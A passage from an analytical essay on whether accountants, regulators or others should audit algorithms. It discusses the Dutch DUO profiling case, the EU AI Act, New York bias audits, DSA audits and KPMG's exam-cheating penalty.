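The education minister told the Tweede Kamer that he had separately commissioned the accounting firm PwC. PwC studied how the checks had come about, DUO's procedures, the effects on students and the agency's communication with the ministry. It concluded that the system had indirectly discriminated against students from ethnic minorities, DutchNews.nl (2024) reported. The minister also cited PwC's finding that data on origin had played no direct part in the selection. By May 2024 a member of parliament was asking about a news report that the discrimination was worse than first thought, according to the Tweede Kamer's *Vragen gesteld door de leden der Kamer* (2024).

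Students with a non-European migration background scored higher on the criteria, so DUO selected them more often for checks and home visits. The data protection authority found no objective justification for the criteria and concluded in November 2024 that DUO's use of the data was discriminatory and therefore unlawful, Computable reports.

The authority could rule that a difference broke the law, whereas Algorithm Audit and PwC could only measure it or explain how it arose. KPMG's auditor of the loan app also lacks that power when deciding whether a gap of 12 percentage points is acceptable. But the authority ruled 17 months after the journalists' report, and DUO had already dropped the profile by then.

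The case also provides some evidence for Klous's position. Algorithm Audit worked for DUO, and PwC worked for the minister responsible for DUO, yet both reported findings their clients can't have wanted to hear. The evidence is weaker because the press had already reported the story, so neither client had much to gain from a reassuring report.

### Can a central authority handle the volume?

Klous argued in 2017 that no central body could check so many algorithms alone. The Court of Audit's figures allow a rough test of this claim. The Court examines three algorithms a year in its annual audits, according to a letter from the interior ministry to parliament (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, *Brief van de staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2025). In 2024 it asked 70 government organisations about their AI, and they reported 433 systems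 in current or past use, 167 of them experimental (DataGuidance, *Netherlands*, 2024). At least 120 were in regular use, and the organisations had paid little or no attention to the risks of almost half of these (NL Times, *Government organizations use at least 120 AI systems*, 2024).

At three a year, the Court would need 40 years to examine those 120 systems once, and most of them would have been replaced several times by then. The count also leaves out municipalities, the private sector and simple algorithms that are not AI. Klous is right that the Court cannot check everything at its present size.

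The figures are weaker evidence of what a public authority could do with more money. Examining all 120 systems every three years would take 40 audits a year, about 13 times the current number. That is a large increase, but a state that audits thousands of tax returns should be able to manage it. The Dutch government has so far spent little. Extra funding for the data protection authority's work on algorithms rose from €1 million in 2023 to €3.6 million a year from 2026, according to a letter to the Tweede Kamer. Private auditors could charge for their work more easily, but they would have to recruit from the same small pool of experts.

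An inspector who can fine companies also doesn't need to visit all of them. Suppose an authority inspects one company in fifty each year, always detects a violation and fines it €5 million. A company that breaks the rules then faces an expected cost of €100,000 a year. If good controls cost €60,000 a year, the company can expect to save money by installing them, even before an inspector visits. If they cost €300,000, a cynical company will risk the fine, and the authority must at least triple either its fines or its visits to deter it.

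The calculation assumes that inspectors recognise a violation when they see one and know which companies to visit. DUO used its profile for eleven years before journalists drew attention to it. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens' *Rapportage AI & Algoritmes Nederland* (2026) warns that incidents often stay hidden, and that organisations have registered only some of their algorithms because few are obliged to. Private auditors could help the public inspector here, as Klous suggested when he proposed that they certify organisations' own reports. They visit every client and could tell the authority where to look, provided the law obliges them to report their findings.

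### Who checks high-risk systems under the EU AI Act?

The EU AI Act, adopted in 2024, leaves most initial checks of high-risk AI systems to the companies that provide them. These systems include many of those that select job applicants, score borrowers or assess claims for public benefits. For most of these uses, the provider, usually the developer, checks its own quality management and technical documentation against the Act's requirements and declares that the system complies. Some biometric systems, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices, must go to a notified body. Notified bodies are independent organisations that member states approve and providers pay.

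Market surveillance authorities, the public inspectors, mostly step in once a system is on the market. They can demand documentation and training data, and the source code if other checks have proved insufficient. They can order a company to correct or withdraw a system, and fines for breaking the high-risk rules can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

Notified bodies are the Act's closest equivalent to Klous's auditors, but the lender in KPMG's example would not need one, because providers check credit-scoring systems themselves. DUO's profile might not have been covered by the Act at all, because the Act's definition of AI excludes systems that only follow rules written by people.

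Most of the high-risk rules were originally due to start on 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and lending, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens wrote in February 2026 that the requirements for hiring systems would take effect in 2026 or 2027, depending on the negotiations. It attributed the delay mainly to slow progress in appointing regulators, funding them and writing the technical standards. On the Commission's timetable, a company selling a loan-scoring system in December 2026 would not yet have to carry out even the self-check.

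### Compulsory audits or resident inspectors?

Two American designs use public power to have AI companies examined closely. Illinois's SB 315 is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (July 2026). The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft in the US Congress, would instead place government evaluators inside AI companies. It would also let the government block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (December 2026) in Transformer, an AI policy publication. The draft has one Republican backer, and most of its measures would start only 18 months after it became law.

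Illinois's approach is much closer to Klous's, especially to his 2017 proposal for compulsory checks. If an audit only confirmed that a developer follows its own safety policy, it would have the same weakness as his 2018 model, because the policy itself might be inadequate. The SAFE AI Act resembles American bank supervision, where government examiners work inside the largest banks. Unlike METR, examiners under the Act would not need permission, but the government would have to compete with the models' developers to hire people who can understand the models.

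Klous's argument about volume is also weak for frontier AI developers. Thousands of organisations use algorithms to rank, score or select people, but only a handful of companies develop frontier models, and a government could afford to put a team in each. Using private auditors to check these companies therefore needs another justification, such as expertise that the government can't recruit.

### Whom do Dutch people want to do the checking?

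KPMG's *Algoritme vertrouwensmonitor 2024* (2025) reports a survey of 1,006 Dutch people in December 2024, in which 85% wanted oversight of algorithms and AI. When asked who should provide it, 30% chose regulators, 24% the government, 18% a ministry for digital affairs, 16% third parties such as accountants, and 10% the organisation itself. KPMG, itself an accounting firm, groups regulators and accountants together as "(independent) third parties" in its commentary, which obscures how much more popular regulators were, at almost twice the share.

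KPMG's *Nationale onderzoek AI vertrouwensmonitor 2025* (2025) surveyed 1,013 people in October 2025, and 80% thought oversight was necessary. Of those, 71% named regulators, 45% a digital ministry, 35% independent third parties and 18% the organisation itself.

The 2024 and 2025 figures for third-party support are not directly comparable, so the apparent doubling may not reflect a real increase. The 2024 answers add up to 100%, which suggests that each person picked one, while the 2025 answers add up to 171%, so people could evidently name several. In 2025, KPMG also dropped the general option "the government", stopped mentioning accountants in the label for third parties, and questioned only people who had heard of AI. The ranking is easier to compare, and regulators came well ahead of third parties in both years. In 2025, 82% also agreed that organisations should have to get their AI checked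 regularly for reliability and fairness, but the statement did not specify who should carry out the checks.

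## Do the objections to commercial auditors hold, and what has been said in reply?

Dutch accountants disagreed about whether they should audit algorithms. In 2019 Jan Middendorp, a member of parliament, called for better oversight of algorithms and saw a role in it for accountants. Mona de Boer, a director at the accounting firm PwC, published an opinion piece in favour, and Marcel Pheijffer, a professor of accountancy, wrote against both. This exchange was described in Accountant (2019) by Wielaard, who was hardly neutral as Klous's co-author. Pheijffer was not answering Klous, but his objections apply to Klous's proposal too.

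### Do accountants know enough about algorithms?

Pheijffer asked, rhetorically, whether accountants were equipped to audit algorithms and, if so, which of the official learning goals of their training covered the subject, and in what depth. Pieter de Kok, whose firm Coney specialises in data-driven auditing, added that only a handful of accountants really understood developments such as machine learning. De Kok's criticism is harder for supporters of the idea to dismiss than Pheijffer's, because they can't attribute it to a dislike of technology.

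NBA, the accountants' professional body, largely agreed. Its *Van bankzitter naar sterspeler* (2019) describes a growing shortage of accountants who combine mathematics and statistics with knowledge of the client's business. Eight months later, in its *WHAT/IF* paper, NBA conceded that training paid too little attention to the skills needed for algorithms and that only a fairly small group of specialists had them. It proposed that specialist auditors, rather than ordinary accountants, do the work. Staff from all four of the largest accounting firms contributed to the paper, which makes the concession more credible because it went against the firms' interests.

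The same paper cites as an advantage that accounting firms can scale up through their worldwide networks. That is hard to reconcile with the shortage of experts, because firms can only send experts they already have.

Training has improved since then. In *Slimme symbiose*, Theo-Jan Renkema (2025), who teaches at Tilburg University and is a senior auditor at Rabobank, describes the university's specialisation in data and AI for IT auditors. Its students have checked a property valuation system, among other things. Renkema still doubts whether traditional auditors can and want to learn the necessary mathematics, and he wants them to work with data scientists, AI experts and lawyers.

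Using specialists is a reasonable answer, and auditors of company accounts already rely on actuaries to check pension liabilities. But someone has to judge the specialists' work. According to Accountant, some firms with data-driven methods complained that the profession's own quality reviewers did not understand their audits and used a superficial checklist instead. Those firms were auditing accounts, and a learning system would be harder to follow. The competence objection weakens Klous's argument that private auditors could handle the volume, but it doesn't rule out his model.

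### Would the public misunderstand the opinion?

Pheijffer also warned of a new expectation gap, a difference between what the public thinks an audit guarantees and what it covers. A person who was refused a loan might think an auditor's approval means the refusal was fair, but under the 2018 model the auditor would have assessed only how the lender governs its algorithms.

Klous and de Boer replied that an agreed testing framework had to come first, and that this would avert the danger. A framework helps by setting out what the auditor has to check, but it can't settle what people expect, which NBA noted differs from person to person and changes over time. Some people may expect an algorithm to make no mistakes, while others may expect it only to do at least as well as the official it replaces. Suppose officials wrongly refuse 4% of benefit claims and an algorithm wrongly refuses 3% (invented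 figures). The algorithm fails the first standard but meets the second, and an auditor could correctly report either result.

The framework now exists only in part. In 2020 there were no generally accepted standards, and NBA observed that the firms doing the first audits were in effect setting the norm themselves. The Court of Audit's list has since given government auditors something to test controls against. But Renkema said in September 2025 that the field still had no fixed norms, proven standards or worked-out audit programmes, although the first frameworks had begun to appear. NBA's *Programma deelsessie Artificial Intelligence*, for a members' session in June 2025, still asked whether the profession needed a policy on AI and on new subjects for assurance.

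Klous's condition is therefore unmet for some of the questions the public cares about most, such as how large a difference between groups is acceptable. KPMG sells AI assurance anyway, using criteria it agrees with each client. That can be a legitimate service if the report states the criteria clearly, but such criteria fall short of the agreed framework that Klous reportedly wanted first.

The Dutch accounting theorist Théodore Limperg wrote in 1933 that an accountant must not raise greater expectations than the work justifies. This makes accountants responsible for the gap between what the public expects of an audit and what it delivers. Pheijffer (2020), in *Accountants*, agrees, and complains that his colleagues use the term "expectation gap" to blame the public. He sees a performance gap instead, meaning that accountants fall short of what the law and their own standards require. He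 cites an official monitoring committee's review of more than 2,000 inspections in the Netherlands and abroad, in which over 30% of audit files were inadequate. Firms' internal inspectors had often passed the files that the Dutch regulator failed.

These figures are for audits of company accounts, and regulators often choose risky files to inspect, so the share of all audits that are deficient may be lower. The figures are still a problem for Klous because his argument relies on the success of financial audits. If so many inspected files are deficient in a field with detailed rules and a century of practice, a testing framework alone won't make audits of algorithms reliable.

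### Should accountants judge ethics?

Rachel Botsman, who wrote *Who Can You Trust?*, objected to accountants' authority rather than their skills. She told Wielaard (2017), in *Wie controleert het algoritme?*, that accountants belong to a world of institutional trust that people now doubt, and she saw no role for them in judging the ethics and intentions of algorithms. In her view, people increasingly trust each other, through ratings and online platforms, more than they trust banks, politicians or auditors. She wanted new rules and an approach to assurance that was no longer central and top-down.

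Wielaard replied with the "million eyes" principle from the book he had just written with Klous, under which many individuals check a system together, as volunteers correct each other on Wikipedia. He gave the example of CivicScape, a developer of crime-prediction software, which had published its algorithm so that outsiders could look for discrimination. He also cited the security company Kaspersky. Facing allegations of Russian government interference, it had announced that outside experts could inspect its source code and that customers could read their findings at special centres. Wielaard suggested that accountants could organise such checks, provided they worked closely with specialists. Botsman was not persuaded by the million eyes principle and expected distributed trust to come mainly from companies' own innovations.

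The proposal has merit as a way to find faults. Outsiders exposed the problems at DUO and obtained the documents on Rotterdam's welfare algorithm. If the developer of the American health-care algorithm had published its training target, a doctor might have objected that cost is a poor measure of illness. But proving that algorithm's bias required confidential patient records, whereas Wikipedia's volunteers can check claims against public sources. Volunteers also choose what interests them, and few will choose to examine a rent-benefit system. An organiser could direct them to neglected systems and arrange safe access to data. But if the company under scrutiny pays the organiser, it may prefer one who invites sympathetic reviewers.

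Having many reviewers does not settle what is ethical either. Tamas Erkelens, an Amsterdam official, gave a better answer to that part of Botsman's objection. He told van der Sangen, in *Study on fair algorithms for policy-making*, that the elected city council must set the conditions for algorithms. Auditors could then check whether the city meets them without claiming moral authority. This would fit Klous's 2018 model. It fits less well with his 2017 paper, which left such judgements to the auditors, although it also called the government the primary guardian of responsible data analysis.

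Botsman also overstated the collapse of trust in institutions, since the public's first choice in KPMG's surveys was regulators, which are institutions too. The surveys give more support to her doubts about accountants, who were much less popular.

### Who pays the auditor, and who designed the controls?

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors. An auditor who reports bad news may lose the client, and the loss is greater if the firm also hopes to sell that client advice. ESB's *Accountants doorgelicht* (2020), a collection of articles by economists and accountants, says that the four largest firms earn a good part of their income from advice, where competition is stronger than in auditing. This can tempt them to overlook problems. The editor, Jasper Lukkezen, adds that nobody can properly prove a link between commercial pressure and accounting scandals, because dealings between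 auditors and clients are confidential.

Contributors to the collection disagree about the remedy. Rik Blijham wants an intermediary to hire the auditor, while Herman van Brenk and Remko Renes suggest that a government service do the audits. Arjan Brouwer defends firms that combine auditing with advice, arguing that this improves audits. None of these arguments was directed at Klous, but Brouwer's is stronger for algorithms than for accounts. The data scientists who build and repair models know best how they fail, and a large firm is likely to employ many of them in its advisory branch. Using them in audits would answer the competence objection but worsen the conflict of interest.

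The conflict is greatest in self-review, when a firm audits work it helped to design. KPMG's work for Amsterdam shows how this could arise. In February 2019, KPMG launched AI In Control, a set of methods and services for managing AI, with Klous as its global lead (KPMG, 2019). It said it was working with Amsterdam to assess the system through which residents report problems such as rubbish in the street. The algorithm identified the type of problem and the responsible department, and the city planned to let it set priorities as well. KPMG pointed out that the algorithm might learn misleading patterns from the location of the reports. For example, if residents of some neighbourhoods report less often, a system that learns from the number of reports could give those streets a low priority.

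In a later description of the project, KPMG says it developed a governance framework and that its method helped to identify the risks in designing and delivering such algorithms. According to a government answer in Tweede Kamer's *Vragen van de leden Middendorp en Van den Bosch* (2019), Amsterdam itself wanted to start by developing frameworks for auditing algorithms it had built or bought.

KPMG's two accounts describe assessment and advice. Neither mentions an independent audit opinion that residents could rely on, so the project is not an example of self-review. It would have become one if KPMG had then given an opinion on the controls in its own framework. It is easy to imagine KPMG taking that step, because the AI In Control package included setting up criteria for AI systems, putting controls in place and assessing whether controls were ready. Accountants' professional rules require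 them to deal with self-review in assurance work, but those rules may not bind a data scientist who sells "algorithm audits" without being an accountant.

Klous's 2017 paper, *Data-analyse binnen een maatschappelijke normenkader*, requires an organisation that puts the public interest first and never damages the trust society places in it. But it does not discuss what happens when an auditor depends on a client's fee or has advised on the controls. Good intentions are a weak safeguard against either problem, because an auditor who sincerely wants to serve the public can still be slow to see a fault in a colleague's design.

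### KPMG's exam cheating

KPMG's Dutch audit firm failed Klous's standard in the years when he was promoting it. On 10 April 2024 the American audit regulator, the PCAOB, fined KPMG Netherlands $25 million, the largest penalty it had ever imposed. PCAOB (2024) found that hundreds of staff had shared answers to compulsory training tests between 2017 and 2022, including tests on professional ethics and independence. Ho (2024), in *US Audit Regulator Imposes Record Penalty on KPMG Netherlands for Exam Cheating*, puts the number at more than 500. The cheating involved partners and the head of assurance, Marc Hogeboom, whom the regulator fined $150,000 and barred permanently from the firms it oversees. KPMG Netherlands and Hogeboom settled without admitting or denying the findings.

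KPMG also made a false statement to its regulator, which was worse than the cheating. It said it had known nothing about shared answers until a whistleblower came forward in July 2022. Its management and supervisory boards had both reviewed that statement, even though members of each had taken part in the sharing. The case shows that even the leaders of a large firm can fall far short of the openness towards regulators that Klous asked for.

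The case doesn't show that KPMG's audit opinions were wrong, and the regulator's announcement mentions neither Klous nor audits of algorithms. Klous signed his 2017 paper for KPMG's advisory branch, while the regulator penalised its audit firm. KPMG Netherlands was not unusual either, as the regulator had penalised nine firms over shared answers since 2021. The case is better evidence for supervising auditors than for abandoning them. A public regulator with the power to investigate and fine did eventually act, though it needed a whistleblower first. Anyone who adopts Klous's model for algorithms would need such a regulator too.

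### Would compulsory audits become box-ticking?

Some remedies for the other objections increase the risk of bureaucracy that van Praat and Klous warned about in 2018. ESB explains that detailed standards make an audit depend less on who carries it out, which is useful when people doubt the auditor's motives. But standards also let auditors defend their work by saying that the accounts meet the norm, when readers want to know whether the accounts are good. One accountant described the effect as raising the floor and lowering the ceiling. An agreed framework for algorithms could do the same by stopping the worst auditors from approving just anything, while discouraging the best from asking whether the algorithm pursues the right goal.

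New York City has tried compulsory audits. Since July 2023 it has prohibited employers from using AI to screen staff without a bias audit, as Lighthouse Reports notes. The law requires an outcome test, in which an auditor compares how often the tool selects people of different sexes and ethnic groups, and the employer publishes a summary. If a tool selects 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio is 0.75. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a poor one and keep using the tool.

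Lucas Wright and colleagues (2024) checked 391 employers for *Null Compliance* and found audit reports from only 18 and the required notices to applicants from 13. The rest didn't necessarily break the law, because the law covers only tools that weigh heavily in a decision, and employers largely judge for themselves whether theirs do. Enforcement was weak. New York's state comptroller reported in December 2025 that the city agency responsible had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of non-compliance, while the comptroller's own auditors found at least 17 possible cases among the same companies.

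Most of the New York employers had published no audit at all, so box-ticking was not the main problem there. The law's narrow scope and weak enforcement made audits easy to avoid. This supports Klous's 2017 proposal, which included public oversight, more than the voluntary model of 2018.

The EU's Digital Services Act is stricter. Article 37 requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit every year, and accounting firms including EY and KPMG have carried out some of them. The article limits conflicts of interest by barring auditors from selling the platform other services related to the audited matters in the 12 months before or after the audit. Fees may not depend on the result, and no firm may audit the same platform for more than ten years in a row. Under such a rule, KPMG could not have audited its own framework for Amsterdam straight after designing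 it. But platforms still choose their auditors, so a firm that wants to keep the work has a reason not to offend them.

The Act also leaves plenty of room for box-ticking. Platforms must assess the risks they pose to society, such as risks to elections or children, and take reasonable and effective measures against them. An auditor can easily confirm that a platform has written a risk assessment and held the meetings described in it. Finding out whether the platform's recommendations harm teenagers requires experiments, access to data and a view on how much harm is too much. Auditors who cannot examine something or reach an opinion on it must explain why in their report. Regulators and researchers may find those explanations more useful than the opinion, because they show what nobody has yet examined.
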